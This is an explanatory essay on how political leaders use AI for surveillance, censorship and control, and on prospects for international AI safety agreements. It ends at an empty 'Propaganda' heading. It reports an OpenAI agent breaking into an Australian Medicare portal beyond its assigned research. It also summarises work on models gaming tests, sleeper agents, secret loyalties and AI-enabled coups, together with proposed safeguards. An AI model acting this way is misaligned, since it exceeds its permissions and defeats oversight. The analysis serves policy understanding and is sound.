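# Political leaders' misuse of AI and the prospects for international agreement on AI safety

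## What would coordination on AI safety involve, and why do political leaders matter to it?

Coordination on AI safety means any arrangement in which governments adjust their conduct together to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Such arrangements range from a hotline for warnings between two capitals to a joint halt on building more capable systems. Political leaders matter because they decide whether their governments take part, and because some of them already use AI to watch, silence or outmanoeuvre opponents at home. It is unclear whether this use of AI makes agreement harder, or by how much. Governments often treat the question as settled by calling one another "bad actors", but that charge needs to meet the same standard of evidence whichever country is accused.

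### Frontier AI and its dangers

Most of the worry concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, uses "general-purpose" for systems that can do many kinds of task, from writing text to operating a computer. Developers train these systems rather than programming their abilities line by line. Training uses very large amounts of data to adjust the strengths of the connections in a network of simple processing units. Engineers call these strengths weights. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the companies that can do it are overwhelmingly in the United States and China, as Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, points out. Any serious agreement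 therefore has to include those two governments.

Because AI systems acquire their abilities through training, developers cannot fully predict how they will behave. This raises the fear of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They argue that a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the chance, such as access to cloud computers or a power grid. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the trouble early. The assessment found that existing systems were not capable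 enough to cause loss of control, partly because they lost track of long tasks, but its evidence stops in December 2025.

The other danger is deliberate misuse. Criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations, and in one competition an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The risk from biological weapons is less clear. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, though nobody knows to what extent the practical difficulties of laboratory work would still stop them. Both are problems of dual-use technology, which has peaceful uses as well as harmful or military ones. For example, a program that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for attackers.

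A government cannot keep these dangers out just by being careful, because pathogens and computer networks cross borders, and nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them.

### An intrusion in Australia

A fairly mild case from June 2026 illustrates the kind of problem governments would have to coordinate on. An agent running inside OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had been assigned to research medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to access non-public data held by the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out this timeline, based on documents tabled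 in the Australian parliament.

The harm seems to have been small. *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, although Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, spoke of "extreme concern". The delay in telling Australia is more instructive. OpenAI's security team had noted the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of old test and training runs. The company told Australia on 10 September, in an email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff there first looked at the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took about another week to reach the prime minister's office. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the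 response "was not good enough" and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents in which agents did things their users had not intended.

This was probably not loss of control in any strict sense. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion, and nothing in the published timeline suggests that it tried to stop the agent and failed. But if the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, an intrusion from an American company's computers that went unexplained for twelve weeks would have looked a lot like espionage, and Beijing would have had no obvious way to tell the difference.

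### Forms of coordination, from least to most demanding

An incident channel, a direct line by which governments warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks, is the least demanding form of coordination because no government has to slow AI development or open its laboratories to another. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explained that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He thought an agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare intrusion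 would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's, so even this limited arrangement requires further negotiation.

Exchanging methods for testing AI systems goes further, since each side shows the other how it looks for danger. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected such an exchange with China to cover the testing of advanced models before release. Governments have much to share about testing. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability can go undetected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an attempt to agree on an international research agenda, includes both the evaluation of systems and the assessment of loss-of-control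 risk. But a good test of a dangerous ability partly describes that ability, so a government that shares its method for measuring how well a model attacks power grids also reveals something about how to attack them.

A ban on a particular use forbids one application of a technology without restricting the technology itself. In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). A government gives up little when it promises to avoid a use it never wanted, which may be why this agreement was possible. Such bans also do nothing about an AI agent that misbehaves in a company's test environment.

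Governments might agree to limit AI development itself, for instance by banning the training of any system with more than a set amount of computing power, or the building of any system that passes a certain test of dangerous ability. Between rivals, such an agreement needs verification, a way for each side to check that the other is complying, and this would involve checks inside laboratories and data centres. Chatham House thinks verified limits are currently politically untenable for both China and the United States. In its view, China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. This is an outside institute's reading of the two governments' positions, which could change.

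A pause would temporarily stop all frontier AI development. It has the same difficulties as a limit, but they are more severe, because anyone who cheats keeps advancing while the others have stopped. Opponents of a moratorium make a similar argument when they say that the winner of the race would hold an advantage no rival could match.

Governments have not agreed to these measures in order of how much they demand. The nuclear promise of 2024 came almost two years before the agreement on an incident channel, which seems to demand less. How much a government must reveal or give up is therefore only part of what decides whether it signs.

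### Three meanings of "bad actor"

Coordination also depends on who is in office. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI talks after the Peru accord but had found little interest. That changed in the spring of 2026, when Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with formidable hacking abilities, alarmed both the American and Chinese governments. Sullivan also said that Chinese officials naturally treat any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

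Such suspicion rests on a judgement about the other side's leaders, usually shortened to "bad actor". The term can mean a ruler who has harmful aims, one who breaks promises, or one whom nobody at home can restrain. A ruler can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others, though people often assume that they go together.

Stalin's aims were clearly harmful, yet he kept his trade agreement with Nazi Germany until Hitler broke it by invading in June 1941. Soviet trains were still carrying supplies across the border in the last hours before the invasion.

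Governments can break international promises without sinister aims, as those of France and Germany did in the early 2000s. As members of the euro, both countries had agreed to keep their budget deficits under 3% of national income, but both exceeded the limit several years running. In November 2003, European finance ministers suspended the penalty procedure against them. The two countries' leaders, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder, answered to parliaments, courts and voters throughout, and Schröder lost office after an election in 2005. Domestic checks restrain leaders but do not reliably make them keep international promises, particularly ones that voters dislike.

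Sultan Qaboos of Oman faced hardly any such checks. He ruled from 1970 to 2020, for most of that time as his own prime minister, defence minister and foreign minister, and his government jailed critics. The United States and Iran still trusted him enough to hold secret nuclear talks in his country. They trusted him personally, and that trust could not automatically pass to his successor.

Other governments can bargain with a ruler whose aims they detest if he keeps his word, and they can demand inspections from one who cheats. An agreement with an unrestrained ruler lasts only as long as he wants it. Elections can also produce abrupt reversals. Chatham House argues that American withdrawals from climate accords and the World Health Organization have weakened the institutions of international governance. Leaving a treaty through its exit clause is not cheating, but it may still harm partners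 who had planned around the treaty.

### Authoritarian, personalist and populist

Writers often use "authoritarian", "personalist" and "populist" interchangeably, but the terms have different meanings. An authoritarian government is one whose rulers cannot lose power through free and fair elections. Under personalist rule, one leader controls the main decisions, rather than a party, army or legislature. A populist leader claims to speak for the true people against a corrupt elite, and often counts courts, experts and international bodies as part of that elite.

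A government can fit more than one of these labels because "authoritarian" describes how rulers lose office, "personalist" describes who makes the decisions, and "populist" describes the grounds on which a leader claims to govern. Brazil's military regime of 1964 to 1985 was authoritarian but not very personalist, since the army passed the presidency from one general to the next. Hugo Chávez first won the presidency of Venezuela in 1998 as a populist in a competitive election, then made more and more of the decisions himself. Scholars still disagree about when Venezuelan elections stopped being fair. None of the labels means "bad actor" in any of its senses. A populist may have harmless aims, and a party dictatorship may restrain its leader more tightly than a weak parliament does.

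### How a leader's use of AI could affect agreement

A leader's use of AI might plausibly make coordination harder in three ways. Each is a hypothesis with a reasonable argument against it.

Political leaders' misuse of AI may make rival states more afraid of losing the AI race. If a government uses AI to track and silence its own citizens, other governments may reasonably wonder what it would do to them with a decisive lead, and race harder to prevent it. But states have feared powerful neighbours of every political kind, and the United States might well fear a Chinese lead even if China were a democracy. The hypothesis holds only if fear rises and falls with evidence of misuse, beyond what the rival's power alone would explain.

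A leader who uses AI to weaken judges, journalists and opposition politicians may also make his own promises less credible. These people impose some of the penalties for breaking a promise and do much to expose the breach. Other governments believe a promise when breaking it would hurt the leader or be noticed, which political scientists call a credible commitment. However, a leader without effective opponents can push through an unpopular agreement, and no successor can abandon it while he stays in power. The record of such leaders under earlier treaties could help show which effect is stronger.

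Using AI for political control may also give a leader reasons to refuse inspection or limits at home. Inspectors checking a data centre for dangerous research might find the surveillance system running in the same building, and a cap on computing power might restrict a tool that helps keep the leader in office. Refusal alone is weak evidence of this motive, since any government has commercial and military secrets to protect, and democracies turn inspectors away too. Stronger evidence would have to show that governments that rely on AI for political control resist inspection more than similar governments that do not. Some of these leaders may instead have a reason to accept inspection or limits, because a ruler whose police and army depend on AI is vulnerable if he loses control of the systems.

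## How do authoritarian governments use AI to control people, and how well does it work?

What AI does for a ruler partly determines how hard he would fight to keep inspectors away from it. In authoritarian states, it helps the police sort information about people, recognise faces, guess who might cause trouble, censor speech and decide on punishments. There is good evidence that Chinese police forces buy facial recognition after unrest, and some evidence that it reduces later unrest. The evidence that any government can identify its future opponents is much weaker.

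### Collecting data and identifying people

Authoritarian governments can collect much of their surveillance data without AI. Cameras film the street, phones reveal where their owners are, and every card payment leaves a record. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), describes how transport networks, payment systems and smart-city projects in China supply data for surveillance.

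AI matters because no police force could search mass surveillance data by hand. Facial-recognition software converts a picture of a face into numbers, compares them with the numbers for photographs in a database, and reports the closest matches. In 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang, a province in north-eastern China, signed a contract for a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can sort text on a similar scale. OECD's *China's AI-Driven Censorship and Surveillance Target Human Rights* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the Chinese government and technology companies using language models to monitor communications in minority languages, which presumably few police officers can read.

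Russian police appear to have used facial recognition even in response to a small protest. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, a messaging app, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about $300 at the time. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Evidence from closed states is often indirect, and in this case the judges had to infer from the circumstances that police had used facial recognition to find him, because Russia had never plainly confirmed it.

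### Predicting who will act

In 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who had asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in western China. According to Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project*, the system would track Uyghurs' movements, compare them with police records and issue early warnings when they travelled. Such a system would hardly predict anything, because its designers would have already decided that a Uyghur arriving in town is a risk, and the software would only report the arrival.

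OpenAI also banned a user who wanted promotional material for a "probe" that would scan foreign social media for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. The company could not confirm that any Chinese agency had used the probe. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes another group of accounts, probably Chinese, whose requests included help designing social media monitoring systems. These cases are stronger evidence that people want such tools than that the tools exist or work. The evidence is also limited because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China and cannot see what the police do with Chinese models.

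### Censoring speech

In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that when a user of WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, sent a colleague a joke about the conversation, the message stayed on the sender's desktop but vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague. The same thing happened to another user who tried the same phrase. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, offers this as an example of censorship that AI makes possible, though a simple list of banned phrases could have had the same effect.

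AI helps censors more with content that has no fixed wording, such as images. For *The Party's AI* (2025), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, tested Chinese language models on 200 images and found that they censored politically sensitive pictures as well as text. In an example from Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), researchers showed a model from the Chinese company Alibaba a photograph of a protest about human rights in Xinjiang, and it described people "holding signs with incorrect statements". A person who relies on this model to describe a photograph gets the government's opinion of it, which may be harder to notice than a deleted post.

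Censorship also damages the data that censors need. A model learns to recognise dissent from examples of it, but people who fear punishment keep quiet or use puns and coded phrases. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma". In a summary of his work in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), he reports an experiment with Chinese censorship data in which AI became less accurate as earlier repression increased. The drop was larger during crises, when people say what they really think and a government most needs its censors to work. More data did not easily fix the problem. Law explains that posts from foreign platforms help only a little, because political slang on Chinese platforms differs from the language used elsewhere. Chinese companies therefore use AI for the first scan and send unclear cases to human reviewers.

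Yang's experiment predates most of the recent progress in language models. A newer model trained on most of the public internet may recognize a new pun much better than a classifier trained only on old deletions. But it would still lack examples of a protest symbol that nobody has used before, such as the blank sheets of paper that Chinese protesters held up in 2022.

### Punishing

ASPI reports that AI has also spread into Chinese courts and prisons, where some systems recommend sentences or predict who will reoffend. A defendant has little hope of challenging such a recommendation when the judge answers to the ruling party.

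Iran has partly automated enforcement of its compulsory headscarf law. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that approved members of the public could use a police app called Nazer to report a woman without a headscarf in a vehicle, giving the number plate, place and time. The system then texted a warning to the vehicle's registered owner, and police could impound the vehicle if the owner ignored the warnings. The mission also found that the authorities had used drones to look for uncovered women and had installed facial recognition at the gate of Amirkabir University in Tehran. Nazer may not need AI, since matching a number plate to an owner is a simple lookup, but it shows how little effort it takes to punish minor disobedience when software identifies people.

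### Does facial recognition reduce unrest?

The most careful measurement covers China in the 2010s. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined three sets of records. The first lists 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. The second contains 28,023 contracts in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies, drawn from almost three million government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019. The third contains the software registrations of 7,837 such companies.

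They first found that prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest rose. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely figures typically vary), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, so the police seem to have been reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it.

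Something else, such as a changing local economy, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To account for this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather to predict unrest. On days with unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and poor visibility helped to predict whether a prefecture had unrest too, and thunder has no obvious connection with police software purchases. The estimated effect of this weather-driven unrest on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. That is probably too high, because the method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 different splits was 0.24.

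It is harder to find out whether the purchases work. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when the weather favoured unrest, and whether prefectures that already had more police facial recognition reacted less. With everything in standard deviations from the average, their basic estimate is roughly:

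effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × (police facial recognition already bought)

The effect is thus 0.92 in a prefecture with an average amount of the technology and 0.69 in one a standard deviation above average, a reduction of a quarter. The reduction was half or more where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras without the software made no detectable difference, and neither did AI that other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had bought. The second result counts against the idea that well-run places simply buy more technology and have less unrest.

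The estimate is imprecise. In the version with the most controls, the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 2% to one of more than half. "Unrest" also covers more than protests, which make up only a quarter of the events. The rest are demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott. Beraja and colleagues claim only that AI provides part of the state's power to coerce, not that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

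They also found that working for the police helped the companies. Firms that won their first security contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Companies without contracts did not seem to lose out. One likely reason for the contractors' gains is access to police data, since software that has learned from millions of faces for the police can also recognise customers in a shop. The product count includes major upgrades, however, and the economists describe most of the products as small inventions.

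If the same is true of newer AI, a Chinese government that agreed to limit its AI companies would restrict both its police and a successful industry. But the study's data end in 2020, about two years before ChatGPT appeared. The facial recognition that had these effects was very different from a frontier system, so a limit on training frontier AI would not affect it. Later research on language models, including ASPI's, shows what the models do but does not measure whether people protest less.

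### Who sells surveillance to whom

The same four economists later counted 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI made between 2008 and 2021 (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*). Chinese companies made 250 of them and American companies 215, a smaller lead than China's reputation might suggest.

China and the United States differed more in who their customers were. The average authoritarian state or weak democracy made 2.2 surveillance AI deals with Chinese sellers and 0.8 with American ones, while the average mature democracy made 1.6 with Chinese sellers and 2.4 with American ones. Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI overall, averaging 18.2 deals each, compared with 8.5 for authoritarian states and weak democracies. But when the economists compared this trade with trade in other advanced technologies, authoritarian states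 and weak democracies were unusually likely to import surveillance AI, especially from China. Neither group was unusually likely to import it from the United States.

Authoritarian states and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance technology from China in years of domestic unrest, and their political institutions tended to get worse at the same time. The technology may have helped to weaken those institutions, but it is equally possible that governments already becoming more repressive bought it as part of that effort. The data come from company announcements and news reports, so they miss secret sales. American companies might also keep quiet about embarrassing customers, though the main comparisons hold when the economists leave out American exports.

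Newer evidence comes from internal files leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company whose customers for internet filtering and surveillance included Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Myanmar. InterSecLab, a research group, analysed the files in 2025. According to Law, they describe AI that searches network traffic for unusual patterns and flags certain users as suspicious. Human analysts then check the alerts and adjust the system's sensitivity. This goes well beyond matching faces, because the buyer can watch and block a large part of a country's internet traffic. But one company's files cannot show China's share of the market or what its foreign competitors sold in the same years.

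### Is digital repression increasing?

In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) report that the world's mean score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. The number of countries above the mean rose from 86 to 91. They say repression intensified in authoritarian states including China, Russia, North Korea, Turkmenistan and Myanmar, though scores also rose in some democracies. They have no doubt that the spread of AI is a big factor.

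They may be right, but the index cannot show it because none of its variables isolates AI. In *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)*, Feldstein (2025) builds the score from eight variables in the Digital Society Project, a survey of experts on each country, using factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a common pattern behind several measures. The variables cover practices such as internet shutdowns, censorship and monitoring of social media, and arrests for political posts. Shutdowns count as digital repression even though they need no AI. Iran cut off almost all internet access for several days in June 2025, during its war with Israel, and Russia repeatedly switched off mobile internet in many regions that year, citing the danger from drones.

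The scores have no natural unit, so a rise from 0.12 to 0.16 does not mean that repression grew by a third. To isolate AI's contribution, researchers would need to compare similar governments that adopted it at different times, much as Beraja and colleagues compared Chinese prefectures.

### Why prediction produces so many false alarms

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) doubt that AI can give rulers the control they hope for. A system that predicts who is dangerous produces a probability, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the police act. If the threshold is lowered, the police catch more real opponents but also punish more innocent people, who may turn against the government as a result. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this tradeoff "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that more data or better engineering will not remove it.

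Serious opponents are rare, so a system that sounds accurate can still flag mostly the wrong people. Suppose a city of 1,000,000 people contains 100 protest organisers. A system that catches 90% of organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90 organisers and 9,999 other people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. A stricter system might wrongly flag only 0.1% of everyone else, or about 1,000 people, but catch only half the organisers. The table gives two more cases.

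| System | Organisers flagged | Organisers missed | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 50 | 50 | about 1,000 | 4.8% |
| Better model: catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 95 | 5 | about 100 | 49% |
| The 90% and 1% system, then a separate check with the same error rates | 81 | 19 | about 100 | 45% |

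The better model beats both of the original systems on both kinds of error. Any given system still requires a choice of threshold, as Anastasopoulos and Lian say, but a better system offers better options. It is unclear how much better a real system could get. For half its flags to be correct, a system that catches 90% of organisers would have to wrongly flag fewer than one innocent person in 10,000. It would also have to learn from very few examples of real organisers, who would be trying to avoid detection. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention citizens who wear masks, use coded language and move to private chats. In an interview with Gultasli, *AI May Transform Populism by Mobilizing Highly Skilled Workers*, Anastasopoulos adds that local Chinese officials play down signs of instability in their reports to Beijing, so the systems learn from bad data.

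The second check is probably the easier route for a police state. Officers can use informants or read messages to check the 10,089 people the first system flags, and act only when this also turns up something. In the table the two checks make their mistakes independently, but in practice the second will often repeat the first one's mistakes, because an officer who reads a suspect's messages already expects to find something. Thousands of extra checks also take a lot of staff, though China already has neighbourhood committees and local police stations that could do some of them.

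China's experience offers only loose support for the theory. Anastasopoulos and Lian point to cycles of tightening and sudden loosening, which they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is the end of the "zero covid" policy. Beijing dropped most of its restrictions on 7 December 2022, shortly after nationwide protests in November. But the economy was also under strain, and the controls had targeted a virus rather than people likely to protest. Anastasopoulos's other example is a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, when officials gave depositors false covid warnings to stop them from protesting. The public was outraged, and the authorities later disciplined several officials. But those officials knew whom they were stopping, so a more accurate identification system would have served them just as well.

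### Control through fear

An inaccurate AI system may also control people if they believe it is accurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after a prison design in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching. Anastasopoulos says in the University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”* that the power of AI for authoritarian rulers often lies in "the perception that the system sees everything". He expects the fear to fade once people learn what the system misses, but that may take a long time if they risk prison by testing it.

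False alarms could increase or reduce obedience. An innocent person's arrest may frighten the neighbours into staying at home. But people obey partly because they expect the police to leave them alone if they do, and arbitrary arrests weaken that reason to obey. The effect probably depends largely on the punishment. A warning by text message, like those in Iran, angers people less than a prison sentence, so a government that relies on mild penalties can tolerate many more mistakes.

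The results in *AI-tocracy* do not show how much of the effect comes from fear. Unrest may have fallen because police found the organisers, or because would-be protesters believed police would find them. The finding that cameras alone made no difference is weak evidence that police were actually identifying people, since people can see a camera but not the software behind it. However, residents may have heard about the software from the police or the news.

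Even an accurate AI system needs people to act on its output. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that rulers still depend on subordinates who can shirk, defect or disobey. Facial recognition has reduced this dependence a little. In data that Beraja and colleagues collected, local police hiring was lower a year after a department bought the technology, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. Officers still had to make the arrests. If machines replaced them too, a ruler would be closer to seizing or holding power with hardly anyone's cooperation.

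## Could an elected leader use AI to escape the checks on power?

The checks on an elected leader depend on people who can refuse him, and AI might one day do those people's jobs. No leader has yet escaped the checks this way, since existing AI cannot replace an army or a civil service. But elected leaders have already used AI against opponents and critics, and one government has punished a company for limiting the government's use of AI.

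Events in South Korea in 2024 showed how much it can matter when soldiers resist orders. On the night of 3 December, the elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag legislators out of the building. The soldiers held back, enough members got inside to vote against the decree, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

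Even dictators depend on other people's cooperation. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that if AI systems could replace soldiers, officials and other workers, and obeyed one person, he would no longer need to persuade anybody. The paper considers AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and hacking, which Forethought thought plausible within five or ten years. It covers both sudden seizures of power and "backsliding", in which a head of state removes the checks on himself from inside the political system, and describes three ways AI could make either easier.

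### A workforce that obeys one person

A leader could replace the people he depends on with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. The systems would have to do the jobs without human help and put his instructions above the law. Forethought does not expect AI systems to put a leader above the law by default, because armies and legislatures will want systems that obey the law. But vague requirements could still produce such systems. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first.

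The leader would need political support to deploy military AI systems. As commander-in-chief, he has a respectable reason to demand that they obey him, and fear of a foreign army gives everyone else a reason to hurry. He would not have to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening. He could also take a slower route that requires no soldiers. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff, and a leader with cheap, obedient AI officials could use those powers selectively against his opponents.

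Forethought mainly proposes training AI systems to refuse unlawful orders and dividing control over military AI so that no individual commands enough of it to stage a coup. Orders could pass through human officers at several levels, or require approval from several senior people, possibly with a judicial veto. More tentatively, Forethought suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens at home. Dividing control seems the stronger of the two main measures. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities disagree about what is lawful, and a leader with good lawyers can usually find an argument that his orders are. A rule that three people must approve an order is harder to evade through legal argument.

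### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve one person or group. The system would have to behave normally in every test and later act for that person or group. It might also pass the loyalty on to later systems it helped to build. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a behaviour until a particular trigger appears. Forethought judged in 2025 that this kind of deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that it would be hard to slip into a prominent model unnoticed. That could change once AI does most AI development, because fewer people would see what went into a new model.

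The plotter also needs authority and little supervision inside the developer, and the government must then buy the product. A company's chief executive fits these conditions better than a president, who would need the company's help or a state-run AI project. An elected leader may be more likely to be the victim of a secret loyalty than to create one.

Forethought proposes countering this danger with "alignment audits", in which independent investigators search a model for hidden objectives, with access to its inner workings and the data and code behind it. It also recommends dividing development between separate teams and adopting security rules that bind even the most senior executives. Developers could record a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's weights immediately after training, so that any later tampering would show. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty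 already present when training ended. Governments could also buy from several suppliers so that one compromised product could not take over everything, but this fails if all the suppliers used the same AI to design their systems.

### Exclusive access

The third path requires one AI project to be far ahead of the rest, and a handful of people to control who uses the best systems. Forethought thinks a project could get that far ahead once AI speeds up its own development, because a lead of a few months would then mean a large difference in ability. A president might demand access on national security grounds, or merge his country's AI companies into a single state project. He could then use AI to hack opponents, plan campaigns and find loopholes in the constitution, even if the army had no robots.

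To guard against this, Forethought wants developers to disclose what their models can do, including those they use only internally. It also wants legislators from all major parties, auditors and employees to have access to AI that is good at strategy. Other abilities are too dangerous to share so widely. Hacking tools, for example, should go first to the people who protect critical systems. Forethought also advises against a single national project unless other risks make one necessary, though it accepts that centralisation could slow the race between developers and make models harder to steal.

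Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to power. It hopes that many leaders would never try if no easy opportunity arose, and that some safeguards would be hard for a leader to remove alone, since a government cannot simply rewrite a supplier's terms of service. Events in the United States tested this second hope within a year.

### Hungary's banned march

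In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police ban Pride marches in the name of child protection. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its allies held two-thirds of the seats. Anyone who attended a banned march risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and police could use facial recognition to identify them.

The Budapest march went ahead anyway on 28 June 2025, after the city's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared it a municipal event. Estimates of the crowd ranged from about 100,000 to more than 200,000. Police later said they would not penalise the participants, though prosecutors charged Karácsony. Software could have made it easy to identify thousands of marchers, but fining them less than a year before an election would have been politically damaging. Orbán lost that election in April 2026 and left office after sixteen years.

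The law shows that an elected majority was willing to use facial recognition against peaceful assembly. It does not show whether the software worked or how many people stayed at home because of it. Smaller events were easier to punish, and the authorities prosecuted the organiser of a banned march in the city of Pécs. Orbán's defeat does not show that such powers are harmless, because voters had many other grievances, including a weak economy and corruption. But officials still counted the votes against him after he had spent years reshaping the courts, the media and the election rules by ordinary political means. The result is also evidence against the claim, made by some critics, that Hungary's government could no longer lose an election.

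### Immigration enforcement in the United States

The US government uses AI to help immigration officers, who still make the arrests. Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which photographs a person's face and searches government databases for a match. 404 Media, a technology news site, revealed the app in June 2025. It later reported testimony in an Oregon court case that two scans of the same woman had produced two different names. Bennie Thompson, a senior Democrat in Congress, said ICE officials had described a match as definitive, even when a birth certificate contradicts it. This is a political opponent's account, but if it is accurate, officers could detain citizens because the app misidentified them.

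It is less clear whether the government has turned these tools on its critics. In January 2026 an immigration agent in Maine told a woman who was filming him that she counted as a domestic terrorist and would go into a "nice little database". His remark is on video, but the Department of Homeland Security denied having such a database.

A federal court did find political targeting in another case. In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that the administration had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by singling out foreign students and academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian views. News reports had said that the State Department would use AI to search students' social media. At the trial, however, an ICE official described staff working through more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that profiles pro-Palestinian activists. Although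 people did much of this work, AI could let the same number of staff check far more names, which is the growth in state capacity that Forethought expects.

### Propaganda

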